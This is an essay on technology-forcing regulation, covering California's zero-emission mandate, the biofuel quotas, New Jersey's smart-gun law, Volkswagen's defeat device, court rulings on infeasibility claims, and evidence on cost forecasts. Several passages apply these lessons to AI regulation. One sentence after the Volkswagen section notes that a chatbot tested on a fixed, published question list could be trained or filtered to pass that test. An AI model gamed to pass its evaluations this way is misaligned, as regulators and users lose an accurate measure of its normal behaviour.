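The battery was the main cause of the retreat. In 2003 the board admitted that battery cars had not become significantly cheaper since its last revision and had sold only modestly. Only the neighborhood electric vehicle, which goes no faster than 25 miles per hour, had found a commercial market. Under the early credit rules, a 2002 model of this type could earn four times the normal credit if it was in service by a set date, and General Motors and DaimlerChrysler went to court over that date.

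To make compliance easier, the board's 2001 revision gave credits to petrol-electric hybrids, based partly on their fuel economy. In the United States, only the federal government may regulate fuel economy. General Motors and DaimlerChrysler sued on that ground, and in June 2002 a federal judge blocked all the 2001 amendments for the 2003 and 2004 model years. The board thought it would win on appeal but rewrote the rule to remove every reference to fuel economy.

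California's regulator then favored hydrogen cars over battery cars, which went on to win the market. Under the 2003 revision, a long-range, fast-refueling vehicle, which in practice meant a hydrogen fuel-cell car, earned 40 credits, while a full-size battery car earned 12. By 2021 California had only 45 hydrogen stations. A quota that lets firms choose their method loses much of its advantage if the regulator gives some methods more credit than others.

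People disagree about whether the policy failed. Collantes and Sperling (2008), in *The origin of California's zero emission vehicle mandate*, call it arguably one of the most daring and controversial air quality policies ever adopted, and note that some people consider it a failure. Miller and Solomon point out that it rapidly advanced electric vehicle technology and helped bring hybrids to market, because hybrids used the improved batteries and other components. Legal Planet (2024), an environmental law blog, suggests that the mandate may have prompted General Motors to make the EV1, the production version of the Impact. The Impact came before the mandate, though, so the quotas can at most have kept the project going. The board also got the seven carmakers to agree in 1996 to put more than 1,800 cars with advanced batteries on California's roads by 2000. In 1997 Honda leased out a battery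 car that did not use lead-acid batteries, the first such car from a major carmaker.

Californians had bought a total of 500,000 zero-emission vehicles by 2018 and 1.5 million by 2023. The quotas were not the only cause. California was offering buyers rebates of up to $9,000 as early as 2000, and lithium-ion batteries became cheap partly because laptop and phone makers needed them. The state ended up with far more electric cars than critics of the 1990 rule expected, but much later than the board had planned.

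The 2035 target also has a legal problem. California needs a federal waiver to enforce its own car emission rules, and the EPA granted one for the 2022 rule in December 2024. In June 2025 President Trump signed a congressional resolution revoking it, and California and ten other states sued the same day. They argue that the law Congress used to revoke the waiver applies only to federal regulations. Without a waiver, the state cannot enforce the quotas, regardless of how much the cars have improved.

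### Fuel that nobody made

In 2007 Congress ordered Americans to use cellulosic biofuel, which no company was yet making on a commercial scale. The fuel comes from grasses, farm waste and similar plant material, and Congress preferred it to corn ethanol because it produces lower greenhouse gas emissions. The quotas were 100 million gallons for 2010, 250 million for 2011 and 500 million for 2012, but companies produced none in 2010 or 2011.

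The law required oil refiners and importers to buy the fuel. Congress had foreseen that production might fall short, so each year the EPA had to predict output and cut the quota to that level. The EPA predicted 5 million gallons for 2010 and 6.6 million for 2011. After it predicted 8.65 million for 2012, the refiners' trade association sued.

The appeals court ruled for the refiners in January 2013. Judge Williams (2013), in *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency*, objected that the EPA had deliberately set its prediction high. The agency had said it was weighing uncertainty against the goal of "promoting growth in the industry". Williams held that Congress had asked for a neutral prediction, because the adjustment was meant to protect refiners from having to buy fuel that did not exist or pay fines for failing to.

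The EPA argued that a high quota would help create the fuel. In reply, Williams summed up the policy as "Do a good job, cellulosic fuel producers. If you fail, we'll fine your customers." He contrasted it with the earlier technology-forcing rules that the court had upheld, which put pressure on the firms with the relevant expertise rather than on their customers.

This argument would also apply to the carmakers of the 1970s, who did not make catalysts either, yet the mandate on them gave suppliers such as Engelhard a reason to invest. A biofuel company could likewise expect refiners to buy whatever it managed to produce. But carmakers designed the engine around the converter, tested the two together and could switch suppliers, so their own efforts improved the chance of success. A refiner could do little except wait for the fuel and pay. In the investment formula, a bigger fine does not lead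 to more research if the firm paying it has no research to do.

Williams upheld the EPA's refusal to lower the overall quota for advanced biofuels. The agency had said that imported sugarcane ethanol and biodiesel could replace the missing cellulosic fuel. Companies already knew how to make those fuels, so low output seemed to reflect a lack of buyers, which a quota can fix. Cellulosic producers, by contrast, made no fuel even though they had guaranteed buyers.

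Suppliers' claims were also less reliable here than in the catalytic converter case. The EPA's forecasts relied heavily on what the owners of biofuel plants said they would produce. For 2012 it accepted the owners' expected start-up dates, whereas the government's energy statisticians assumed that a new commercial plant would run at only 25% of capacity in its first year. A supplier that stands to gain from a mandate has a reason to be optimistic, just as a firm that has to pay for it has a reason to be pessimistic. Engelhard had a test car to support its claims, but the biofuel companies had no output to support theirs.

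Something similar could happen with chatbots. Many businesses that offer them rent the underlying model from a developer such as OpenAI and cannot retrain it. Fining such a business for a false statement might make it change suppliers or switch the chatbot off.

### A law that discouraged the first sale

A smart gun, or personalized handgun, fires only for an authorized user. New Jersey passed a law in 2002 to bring such guns into general use. It required the state's dealers to stop selling all other handguns to the public three years after smart guns first went on sale anywhere in the United States.

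That made the first sale of a smart gun, in any state, a threat to people who wanted to buy ordinary handguns in New Jersey. In 2014 a shop in California and another in Maryland were preparing to sell the Armatix iP1, a German pistol that worked only near a matching wristwatch. Gun owners protested. The Maryland dealer received death threats and dropped the plan, and the California shop denied that it had ever meant to sell the gun. Later that year New Jersey's attorney general decided that the iP1 did not meet the law's definition, because someone else could fire it if the watch was close enough.

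As with California's two-device rule for exhaust controls, a successful demonstration triggered a requirement that the industry did not want. This time, customers pressured shops not to sell the pistol, and the shops had little to gain from selling one unusual model.

It is uncertain how much the law itself held back the technology. Many gun owners were hostile to smart guns before the law existed. In 2000, customers boycotted Smith & Wesson after it promised the federal government that it would develop smart guns and make other reforms. Early smart guns were also expensive, and buyers doubted that they would fire in an emergency.

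New Jersey replaced the law in July 2019. Under the amended version, once a state commission has approved smart guns that meet its standards, each dealer must stock at least one approved model but may still sell ordinary handguns. In April 2023 a Colorado company, Biofire, began taking orders for a handgun that unlocks by fingerprint or face recognition. The timing is consistent with the old law having been an obstacle, but sensors had also improved a great deal in the meantime.

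### Software that recognized the test

Volkswagen faced a limit on nitrogen oxides that other diesel makers could meet, at a cost. Starting with the 2009 model year, it sold diesel cars in the United States that it advertised as clean and that passed the official test.

Regulators ran the emissions test on rollers in a laboratory, where the car followed a published pattern of speeds and nobody turned the steering wheel. The Volkswagens had software called a defeat device, which detected the test from such clues and switched the emission controls fully on. In ordinary driving the software turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

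Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in the cars and driving them on public roads. In 2014 they reported that two Volkswagen diesels exceeded the limit by 5 to 35 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it, which showed that the limit was achievable. California's regulator then ran its own tests, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted what it had done.

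When a rule has a predictable test, a firm can do the research, fail to comply, or spend a smaller sum on just passing the test. The last option becomes more attractive as the penalty for failing rises, unless the firm also fears getting caught. Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions tests for about six years before it was caught. It then agreed to pay California more than $1 billion, according to the state's timeline, and to invest $800 million there over ten years in zero-emission vehicles, including chargers for electric cars.

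The regulators had known that laboratory tests could mislead, and California adopted new procedures in 1997 to imitate real driving more closely. But a more realistic test cycle does not help much if the software can still detect it. The road measurements worked because the car's software could not detect them. Testing a chatbot with a fixed, published list of questions would have the same weakness as the laboratory tests, since the developer could train the model or set its output filter for those questions.

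### Conditions for success

These cases suggest that a technology-forcing rule is more likely to work under the following conditions:

- **Commitment:** a new government or a worried regulator cannot easily postpone the rule, so firms expect to face it.
- **A reachable target:** someone has already made the technology work, at least in a prototype, and engineers have a plausible way to make it affordable by the deadline.
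- **The right party:** the duty falls on firms that can do the research themselves, or can direct and test the work of their suppliers.
- **A reward for going first:** a firm that demonstrates a solution gains sales or an advantage over its rivals, and does not set off a burden that its customers will blame on it.
- **A sound test:** the regulator measures results in ordinary use, for everyone the product affects, and in ways the firm cannot predict.

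Five cases cannot establish such a list, especially when each was chosen to illustrate one cause of failure. All five are American, and four concern cars or their fuel. A fair test would start with a large set of mandates, chosen without regard to how they turned out, and check whether the successful ones met the conditions more often than the others.

The causes also overlap. Changes of government, a narrow test and reluctant buyers all hindered the airbag rule. California's regulator, like NHTSA, could postpone its own deadlines. It did this repeatedly, so its quotas could equally be an example of weak commitment.

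The 1970 emission limits didn't meet every condition either. Their deadlines slipped by five to eighteen years, and nobody had a proven way to reach the limit for nitrogen oxides when Congress set it. A mandate can evidently work despite some weakness in its commitment and its target, although nobody can say how much.

Commitment has the strongest historical evidence, because Gerard and Lave's comparison involves the same companies in the same decade. But it covers only two rules, which also differed in other ways. Drivers hardly notice a catalytic converter, whereas they noticed the interlock every morning. The conditions about the right party and a sound test depend less on the number of cases, because a fine cannot make a firm do research it has no means of doing, and a test that the product can detect does not measure its normal behavior. The case for rewarding the first firm rests mainly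 on two episodes, Californian exhaust controls in 1964 and the Armatix pistol 50 years later, and the pistol might have failed even without the law.

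## How courts and regulators test a claim that compliance is impossible

When the EPA refused in May 1972 to delay the 1975 limits on car exhaust, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and the truck maker International Harvester went to court. They said no available technology could meet the limits, while the EPA predicted that the technology would arrive in time. The judges of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, had to decide how much each side needed to prove.

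### One car in 500

Judge Leventhal (1973), in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, set out the four conditions Congress had attached to a one-year delay. The EPA could grant it only if it found that:

- the delay was essential to the public interest, or to public health or welfare;
- the carmakers had made all good-faith efforts to meet the limits;
- the applicant had established that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough;
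- neither a study by the National Academy of Sciences nor any other information indicated that the technology was available.

The applicants and eight other carmakers supplied results from 384 test cars. The EPA subpoenaed makers of catalysts and similar devices, who supplied results from another 116. Only one of these 500 cars, a Chrysler, had met the limits, and it passed only if the EPA ignored some high readings that the agency blamed on engine faults. No car had run for the required 50,000 miles.

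Ruckelshaus, the EPA's head, complained that the companies had seldom repeated a test or explained a failure. His staff therefore used the results as the starting point for a forecast:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

The forecast depended heavily on the deterioration factor, which measures how a car's emissions change as it ages. For hydrocarbons from Ford's cars, the EPA used an average factor of 0.80, which meant that the exhaust would get cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences had used 2.5. A car that emits 0.3 grams per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 grams per mile at 50,000 miles under the EPA's factor and 0.75 under the academy's. The limit was 0.41. The EPA never explained why Ford's cars would not deteriorate.

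General Motors had mostly tested a different type of catalyst, so the EPA had no suitable car from the company. It took the emissions of a General Motors car without a converter and assumed that an Engelhard converter would reduce them as effectively as it had reduced those of other cars, mainly Fords. The EPA therefore based its prediction for the whole industry on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical General Motors car.

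### What "available" means

General Motors argued that a technology is available only if it exists when the company applies for the delay. Leventhal rejected this because carmakers needed about two years to prepare their factories for a new model, and their own engineers admitted they could keep improving the design during that time. The EPA could therefore count on improvements that were likely to come soon enough.

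But the EPA needed a reasoned basis for expecting them, which Leventhal treated as the difference between prediction and prophecy. The EPA had acceptably started from parts of existing converters, but it then added a string of unexplained assumptions and gave no margin of error. The academy put the error in the carmakers' data alone at 20 to 30%. The same court similarly objected in 2013 that the EPA had deliberately set its biofuel forecast high.

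Leventhal was inclined to agree with the EPA that carmakers could not call the technology unavailable just because they would have to sell fewer models and engine types. It was enough if people who wanted a new car could generally buy one. Under this reasoning, a developer's claim that it cannot comply without removing features from its chatbot would be weak if a plainer chatbot would satisfy most users.

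The burden of proof fell first on the carmakers, because they had the information about their own cars. They met it by handing over their test results. The EPA replied that the results were not good enough to prove anything, but Leventhal pointed out that the companies had supplied all the data there was and that the agency had not specifically asked for more. The burden then passed to the EPA to show that its forecasting method was reliable, because it had devised the method and knew most about it. Leventhal found that the EPA had not shown this.

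The academy was the main independent source of evidence. In January 1972 it reported that the necessary technology was "not available at this time", but also that the larger manufacturers might comply if they could replace catalysts, average the emissions of different cars and rely on suitable fuel. Leventhal held that the EPA could disagree with the academy only if it gave reasons.

Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed that the case should go back to the EPA, but he did not think judges should assess deterioration factors, because he did not know enough to say whether the agency's statistics were valid. He would have made the EPA open its method to challenge and cross-examination before it decided, even if that took 90 days instead of the 60 the law allowed. His procedure would probably catch a bad assumption sooner, although many of the people best able to spot one worked for the carmakers.

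### Comparing two mistakes

George Allen, an EPA official, explained at the 1972 hearings why he thought refusing a delay was safer than granting one. If the agency refused and the technology was not ready in time, it could still relax the limits. If it granted a delay and the technology was ready, it probably could not reverse the decision, because many people would have relied on the delay.

Leventhal thought the opposite, and a formula makes the disagreement clearer. Let p be the chance that the technology arrives in time, D the cost of wrongly refusing a delay and G the cost of wrongly granting one. Refusal is a mistake only if the technology fails, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × D. Delay is a mistake only if the technology works, so its expected cost is p × G. The regulator should refuse if (1 − p) × D is less than p × G, which simplifies to:

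p > D / (D + G)

The court gave no figures, so the numbers here are only illustrative. If a wrong refusal does nine times as much harm as a wrong grant (D = 9, G = 1), the regulator should refuse a delay only if the probability that the technology will work, p, exceeds 0.9. Allen thought the agency could repair a wrong refusal, which makes D small. If D is 1 and G is 4, p need only exceed 0.2. A regulator that was 70% confident in the technology should then grant the delay on the court's view and refuse it on Allen's.

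Leventhal had several reasons for thinking G was low. The academy expected a one-year delay to have little effect on total pollution, because the 1974 limits already required cars to emit 80% less hydrocarbons and 69% less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars. Strict limits could even increase pollution if the 1975 cars drove so badly that people kept their old ones.

Leventhal weighed this against the jobs that depended on the car industry. The EPA could in theory stop sales of cars that failed, but he was sure it would never do this to the big manufacturers. He expected it to relax the limits at the last moment instead, which would hurt the company that had prepared. Ford had concentrated on the most promising catalyst and seemed to be ahead of General Motors. If General Motors failed, the EPA would probably lower its demands to what General Motors could manage. By then Ford would have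 equipped its factories to meet the original limits, so its cars would be more expensive and perform worse than they needed to.

A firm that expects regulators to relax a requirement late has less incentive to invest in meeting it, because it has less to fear from failing and could even end up worse off if it succeeds. An early delay also disappoints the leading firm, but before it has spent as much.

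Leventhal's estimate of G, the cost of granting a delay, still seems too low. He counted mainly the extra year of pollution and gave less weight to what carmakers would conclude about the next deadline. He recognized a "symbolic compromise" with the goal of clean air, and he argued that a limited safety valve would make it easier to enforce the final deadline of 1976, which he called absolute. The EPA granted another delay in 1975, and Congress rewrote the schedule in 1977. A refusal in 1973 might not have prevented either. But if one delay makes the next more likely, granting it costs more than one year's pollution.

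### What the EPA did next

The court did not order a delay, because the EPA had not yet ruled on good faith or the public interest. It gave the agency 60 days to decide again, and Ruckelshaus issued the new decision on April 11. The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973) reprints it.

The evidence had improved in the meantime. Six General Motors test cars had completed 50,000 miles. Three finished within the limits, and two more came close. Ruckelshaus found that models making up 66% of sales would almost certainly pass the official test, and that the technology was "probably" effective. But he saw a significant risk that he was wrong, and the court had told him to take that risk seriously.

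Ruckelshaus worried most about production. Carmakers would need more than ten million converters in the first year, and nobody had experience making or installing them in such numbers. General Motors and Ford warned of stoppages. He wrote that he might have discounted these warnings if they had come only from carmakers, who had an obvious interest in a delay. But he gave weight to similar warnings from two of their suppliers, Walker Manufacturing and W. R. Grace, which would lose business from a delay.

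He was more skeptical of the companies' claims about catalyst failures. They reported failure rates of 10 to 20%, and Chrysler reported up to 40%, but they often counted any physical damage as a failure. EPA staff compared five melted or cracked catalysts from Ford's tests with 14 sound ones and found no statistically significant difference in how well they worked. With so few catalysts, the staff could easily have missed a real difference. But one badly melted Chrysler catalyst still removed 70% of the hydrocarbons and 90% of the carbon monoxide.

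Ruckelshaus chose to introduce converters in stages. For California, which accounted for about a tenth of the country's new car sales, he set limits that he thought would require a converter on every new car. Elsewhere, carmakers could meet the limits on most models without one.

| Limit (grams per mile) | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| National, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
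| Interim, 1975, outside California | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim, 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Original national limit for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

This limited the harm from either possible mistake. Most of the industry could carry on if production went badly, and if it went well, every manufacturer would have learned to build cars with converters before having to do so nationwide. General Motors and Ford had little basis for objecting to the principle, since both had proposed a California limit that would require converters there.

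### When infeasibility is no objection

The same 1970 law gave power stations and factories less opportunity to argue that compliance was impossible. It required each state to write a plan for making its air safe to breathe, normally within three years. The EPA had to approve any plan that met eight criteria, none of which concerned whether companies could comply.

Missouri's plan limited sulfur dioxide from three coal-fired power stations that Union Electric ran around St. Louis. At the U.S. Supreme Court oral argument in *Union Electric Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the company's lawyer, William Ferrell, said that nobody had invented a scrubber (a device that removes sulfur dioxide from exhaust gas) that would meet the limit. He also said that installing the inadequate scrubbers on the market would cost more than $500 million, and that there was not enough low-sulfur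 coal to meet demand.

The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that claims of infeasibility were "wholly foreign" to the EPA's decision on a state plan. Congress knew that some plans would look infeasible at first, and it wanted companies to try to meet them before anyone struck them down. In a footnote, the Court added that no plan is literally infeasible, because a plant can always comply by shutting down.

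The company could still make its claim elsewhere. It could ask Missouri for a less strict limit or a variance (a temporary exemption), and it might be able to challenge a refusal in state court. The governor could ask the EPA for an extension. If the EPA ordered the company to comply, the agency had to allow a reasonable time. The Court did not decide whether a company could raise infeasibility as a defense once the government sued it for a violation.

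Neither side expected the power stations to close. Ferrell said they would keep running "until the Army tells us to do so or this Court". Peter Taft, for the government, agreed that no court would "turn the lights out". He suggested that a judge could order the company to burn cleaner coal in the worst areas, or to run a research program to find equipment that worked. The judge could then review the order every six months.

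No independent body had tested the company's claim by then. *The Limits of Judicial Review Under the Clean Air Act*, a law review note published before the ruling, points out that no agency had made a decision on infeasibility that the judges could review. To examine the claim, the appeals court would have needed a special master, someone appointed to establish the facts. The Supreme Court decided where Union Electric could make its argument and did not rule on whether the argument was right.

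### A reasonable possibility for the typical firm

In 1978, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal limit for lead in workplace air from 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic meter. Employers had to meet the new limit at once, with respirators if necessary. They then had one to ten years, depending on the industry, to meet it by changing their equipment and working methods. Industry groups challenged nearly every part of the rule, including the finding that it was feasible.

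*United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall* (D.C. Cir. 1981) requires OSHA to prove "a reasonable possibility that the typical firm" can meet an exposure limit in most of its operations. OSHA can point to technology that firms already use, or to a design they could refine and install by the deadline. It must also estimate the costs and show that they are unlikely to threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure, even if some weak firms fail.

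OSHA can rely on evidence from existing plants, expert witnesses and consultants instead of collecting all the data itself. It can also use the industry's own cost estimates and correct them, for example by removing the costs of firms that already comply, but it must explain each correction.

If OSHA succeeds, the court presumes that the limit is feasible, and the burden of proof shifts to employers. An employer that needs more time can apply for a temporary variance, which can last up to three years with renewals. If OSHA cites an employer for a violation, the employer can try to prove that the limit is infeasible in a particular operation or for the whole industry.

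"A reasonable possibility" sounds like a much lower standard than the one the EPA faced in 1973. The two-error formula gives one reason to accept the difference. If OSHA wrongly judged that a workshop could comply, the employer could get relief and keep its workers in respirators, so D was fairly small. A carmaker whose 1975 models failed had no comparable fallback. If OSHA wrongly held back, workers would breathe more lead in the meantime.

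OSHA still had trouble meeting this bar. The court upheld most of the rule but told the agency to reconsider whether it was feasible for some industries. Six of them contested the new findings, and the D.C. Circuit (1991) was still considering their objections 13 years after OSHA issued the rule.

### An interim limit and compulsory research

Kennecott's copper smelter at McGill, Nevada, emitted too much sulfur dioxide to meet the air standards. The state proposed that the company build a plant to turn the gas into sulfuric acid, which would cut emissions by 60%, and reduce production when the weather trapped the gas. The EPA calculated that the smelter needed a cut of 86%, but accepted that the smelter was too unprofitable for the company to afford more than 60% at the time.

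So the agency wrote its own plan, which required Kennecott to cut emissions by 60%. The company could use temporary measures, such as a tall chimney or reduced production, to keep the surrounding air within the standards. It also had to research better controls and install improvements as they became affordable at McGill, until it could meet the standards by cutting emissions alone.

In *Kennecott Copper Corp. v. Train* (1975), Judge Browning upheld an EPA plan that required the company to do research. The company had said that its smelter could pay for the state's plan but would have to close if it also had to do research. Browning answered that both plans required the same immediate capital spending, and that the EPA could not make the company install anything uneconomic at the smelter. Nobody had yet defined the research program, so its cost was unknown.

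The most telling evidence was that two of Kennecott's other smelters already had equipment that could cut sulfur dioxide by 80%. This showed that the obstacle to cuts of up to 80% at McGill was money, not engineering. Without that comparison, the company could have described the obstacle as technical.

Kennecott also wanted permanent credit for a new 750-foot chimney, which by the company's own figures reduced sulfur dioxide at ground level by 92%. The EPA refused, because a tall chimney spreads the gas over a wider area without reducing the amount. An output filter on a chatbot raises a similar problem, so it may be acceptable as a temporary measure but not as a full solution.

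### When only the firm has the data

The EPA could subpoena the carmakers' rivals and suppliers, and it had the academy's reports. If it had depended on the applicants alone, Leventhal's approach would have put it at a disadvantage. A firm that ran few tests, and ran them carelessly, would have had only a few failed results to hand over, and the EPA would have had to build a reliable forecast from them. The good-faith condition should catch such a firm, but a regulator usually needs inside information to prove that a firm hasn't tried.

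The *Union Electric* approach avoids this difficulty because the regulator does not consider feasibility when it approves the limit. A company that wants an exemption later has to reveal enough information to justify one. But if the limit really is impossible to meet, the authorities must either back down or punish a firm for missing it.

The lead ruling seems the most useful guide for AI. A regulator could make its initial case from published experiments on models whose weights are public, and a developer that said its model was different would have to prove it. If the law had presumed that compliance was feasible, OpenAI's refusal to let Canadian investigators examine its systems would have left its claim unproven. The regulator would still have to show that a method could work for the typical developer, and an experiment on a small model might not be enough.

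An order like Kennecott's requires less agreement about what will become feasible, since the firm starts with what it can already do. But the firm runs the research and knows best what an improvement would cost, and each success obliges it to spend more, so it has a reason to hide progress. California's two-device rule gave carmakers a similar reason. The EPA knew better equipment existed because Kennecott had installed it at two other smelters. A developer's unused research would be much harder to find, so a similar order for AI would need outside researchers with access to the model and the test results.

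## How often industry claims of infeasibility have proved right

Courts examine each claim of infeasibility on its own evidence, but knowing how often such claims prove true would help them. The record is more mixed than many writers on regulation suggest. They say such claims are hardly ever true, and their favorite example, vinyl chloride, is a good one.

### Vinyl chloride

Factories make the plastic PVC from a gas called vinyl chloride. Until 1974, American workers could legally breathe air containing 500 parts per million of it. That January, B.F. Goodrich reported that three workers at its PVC plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer so rare that doctors would not expect even one case in a single factory. The researcher Cesare Maltoni had already found the same cancer in rats that breathed the gas. OSHA imposed an emergency limit of 50 parts per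 million in April and a permanent limit of 1 part per million in October.

The industry predicted that OSHA's vinyl chloride limit would ruin it. The Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard*, from an advocacy site that collects failed industry warnings, quotes an objection that any limit below 50 would be "simply a requirement for liquidation of a major industry". The project does not name the speaker, but other evidence shows that this view was common. *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, reports that even OSHA's own consultant thought the limit infeasible and estimated the cost at about $1 billion.

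The industry sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the limit in January 1975. The court said the companies "simply need more faith in their own technological potentialities", since they had made similar predictions about the emergency limit and had then improved their plants within weeks.

The companies met the limit within about 18 months, although OSHA had allowed up to seven years for the engineering changes. A later survey of the industry put the cost at $228 million to $278 million, about a quarter of the consultant's estimate. Prices rose modestly, and the industry lost a small amount of production capacity.

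PVC manufacturers turn vinyl chloride into resin in large closed reactors. Some of the gas does not react and can escape through leaks or from the finished resin. Workers also used to climb into the reactors to scrape resin off the walls, which exposed them to a great deal of gas. Companies achieved most of the improvement through measures OSHA had expected. They sealed leaks, improved ventilation, redesigned reactors and automated some of the work. OSHA had not foreseen a new "stripping" process, which removes leftover gas from the resin and was in commercial use within a year. New production methods also largely ended the scraping, raised productivity and earned license fees for the companies that developed them.

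When the companies called the limit infeasible, they meant both that nobody knew how to meet it and that trying would cost too much. The first claim was reasonable in 1974, because no plant had yet shown that it could reach 1 part per million, but it was out of date within 18 months. The second claim was wrong, but nobody had properly tested it because the industry and the consultant submitted their estimates after OSHA's hearings had ended.

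### Seven other workplace rules

The Office of Technology Assessment compared OSHA's forecasts with the results for eight rules in all.

| Rule | Forecast cost | Actual cost | Did firms comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | About $1 billion (consultant's estimate) | $228–278 million | Yes |
| Cotton dust in textile mills, 1978 | $280 million a year | $83 million a year | Yes |
| Lead in secondary smelters, 1978 | $150 million in equipment | At most $20 million | Mostly not |
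| Ethylene oxide in hospitals, 1984 | $24 million a year | Somewhat more | Yes, and many did more than the rule required |
| Formaldehyde in foundries, 1987 | $11 million a year | $6 million a year | Yes |
| Grain dust, 1987 | $41–69 million a year | Unknown | Largely |
| Optional safety device for power presses, 1988 | $49–77 million a year | Almost nothing | Hardly anyone adopted the device |
| Platforms for maintaining tall buildings, 1989 | Net saving of $1.7 million a year | Between a $0.6 million saving and a $0.4 million cost | Yes |

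Industry representatives had called the rule unworkable in six of these cases, all but the last two. In five of the six, firms complied without much trouble. Textile mills cut dust largely by buying modern machines, which they also needed to compete with foreign producers. OSHA had expected foundries to install ventilation, but most switched to lower-formaldehyde resins that suppliers were already selling when the agency made the rule.

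The exception was secondary smelting, the business of recovering lead from old batteries. The D.C. Circuit had upheld the lead rule for this industry because OSHA had shown a reasonable possibility of compliance. OSHA had counted partly on a new smelting process called Bergsoe, but the only American smelter that used it went bankrupt in the mid-1980s. By 1994 most plants still exceeded even the old limit, which was four times the new one. They gave workers respirators and protective clothing instead, so the low spending does not mean that compliance was cheap.

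The smelters' claim came closer to the truth than the other five. But the price of lead collapsed after 1979, smelters also had to pay for new environmental controls, and OSHA did not enforce its rule strictly. Nobody can tell whether a richer industry under stricter enforcement would have met the limit. Workers still benefited, because their blood lead levels fell markedly.

Regulators also make feasibility claims, and some of those have held up better. OSHA rejected a cotton dust limit for yarn making that was half the one it chose, because only some plants had achieved the lower level, and only in some operations. Researchers who returned to the industry in the early 1980s found no new technology that would have changed OSHA's conclusion. In 1984 OSHA set the limit for ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilize equipment, at 1 part per million. Government health scientists had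 recommended 0.1, but OSHA said that instruments could not reliably measure such low levels. That was true at the time. By 1987 scientists had demonstrated methods that could, but the limit stayed in force.

The eight cases are not a random sample. The Office of Technology Assessment chose several because they were famous or controversial, and took three from studies that others had published. It argued that this strengthened its conclusion, because it had included more than a fair share of expensive and difficult rules. But a case may also become famous because the industry's forecast was badly wrong.

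### Larger samples

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts with actual costs for 28 rules. Forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for three. Regulators made these forecasts, so the result is little direct evidence about industry's claims.

The picture also changes if one looks at the cost of each unit of pollution removed:

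total cost = cost per unit removed × units removed

A regulator can overestimate a rule's total cost while underestimating its cost per unit. Suppose it expects firms to remove 1 million tons of a pollutant at $100 a ton, for a total of $100 million, but they remove 600,000 tons at $110 a ton, for a total of $66 million. Harrington and colleagues found that for EPA and OSHA rules, estimates of unit cost were too high about as often as they were too low. Only rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, consistently cost less per unit than regulators had expected.

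Industry's cost forecasts seem to be less accurate than regulators'. In *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011), Simpson reports that the economist Hart Hodges found industry's estimates too high in all 12 cases he examined, and more than twice the later figure in 11. Some of those later figures were themselves forecasts instead of actual spending, which weakens his result. A consulting firm's 1980 study of five pollution rules found that industry had overestimated capital costs in four cases and the EPA in three.

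Other evidence shows less bias. In 2005 the White House budget office compared cost forecasts with later figures for 40 rules, and found 16 forecasts too high, 12 too low and 12 about right. AGC, a construction contractors' association, argues in *EPA Critiques Its Estimated Rulemaking Cost Calculations* (2012) that the EPA consistently underestimates costs, but it bases this on its own experience, which is hard to check.

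Simpson also argues that counting how many forecasts were too high and how many too low is a poor test of bias. Suppose nine rules cost $50 million each and a tenth costs $550 million, for an average of $100 million. A regulator who cannot tell in advance which rule will be expensive might forecast $100 million for each. Those forecasts would be right on average but too high nine times out of ten. Real costs may well follow this pattern, with most of them modest and a few very large.

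Simpson instead fitted a line to the figures for 18 rules:

actual cost = a + b × forecast cost

If forecasts are right on average, a should be 0 and b should be 1. He estimated b at 0.95, with a standard error of 0.08, and a was close enough to 0 that he could not rule out unbiased forecasts. That does not prove there was no bias, because he had only 18 rules, eight of them Dutch and only one from the EPA. Individual forecasts were often badly wrong, ranging from about a fifth of the later figure to 11 times that figure.

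*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (2021), by Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, is the most careful recent review and covers 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. It calls the earlier evidence that costs are overestimated "largely suggestive", partly because earlier reviews keep reusing the same cases. Its clearest finding is that regulators are bad at predicting how firms will comply. For 10 of the 13 rules, firms complied in ways the EPA had not expected.

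This evidence supports some skepticism when a firm says that a rule will cost too much. It is weaker evidence about claims that no method exists, because most of these studies measured costs. The six disputed OSHA rules come closest to a count of such claims, but they are a small sample.

### Why forecasts go wrong

Regulators often leave innovation out of their forecasts because they must show a court that a known technology will work. Fraas and colleagues found that the EPA had not adequately considered new technology for six of the 13 rules. When it limited arsenic in drinking water, for instance, it ignored filters containing iron because they were still in pilot tests, but many water systems later used them. For another of the six, the biofuel quotas, the EPA instead expected too much of cellulosic fuel.

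Some innovations are very simple. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), an earlier version of the study by Harrington and colleagues, describes a limit on a pesticide residue in cattle. Farmers were expected to have to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but they took various precautions and had to destroy three.

A firm has a reason to exaggerate the cost of a rule it wants to stop, and the carmakers' 1964 claim shows that firms sometimes agree in advance to make such a claim. But a firm can also overestimate the cost in good faith. Before a rule is final, it may not be worth paying engineers to find the cheapest way of meeting it, so the firm quotes the price of equipment already on sale. The regulator then relies on the firm's figures. The industry will soon complain if they are too low, but nobody has a similar reason to complain if they are too high.

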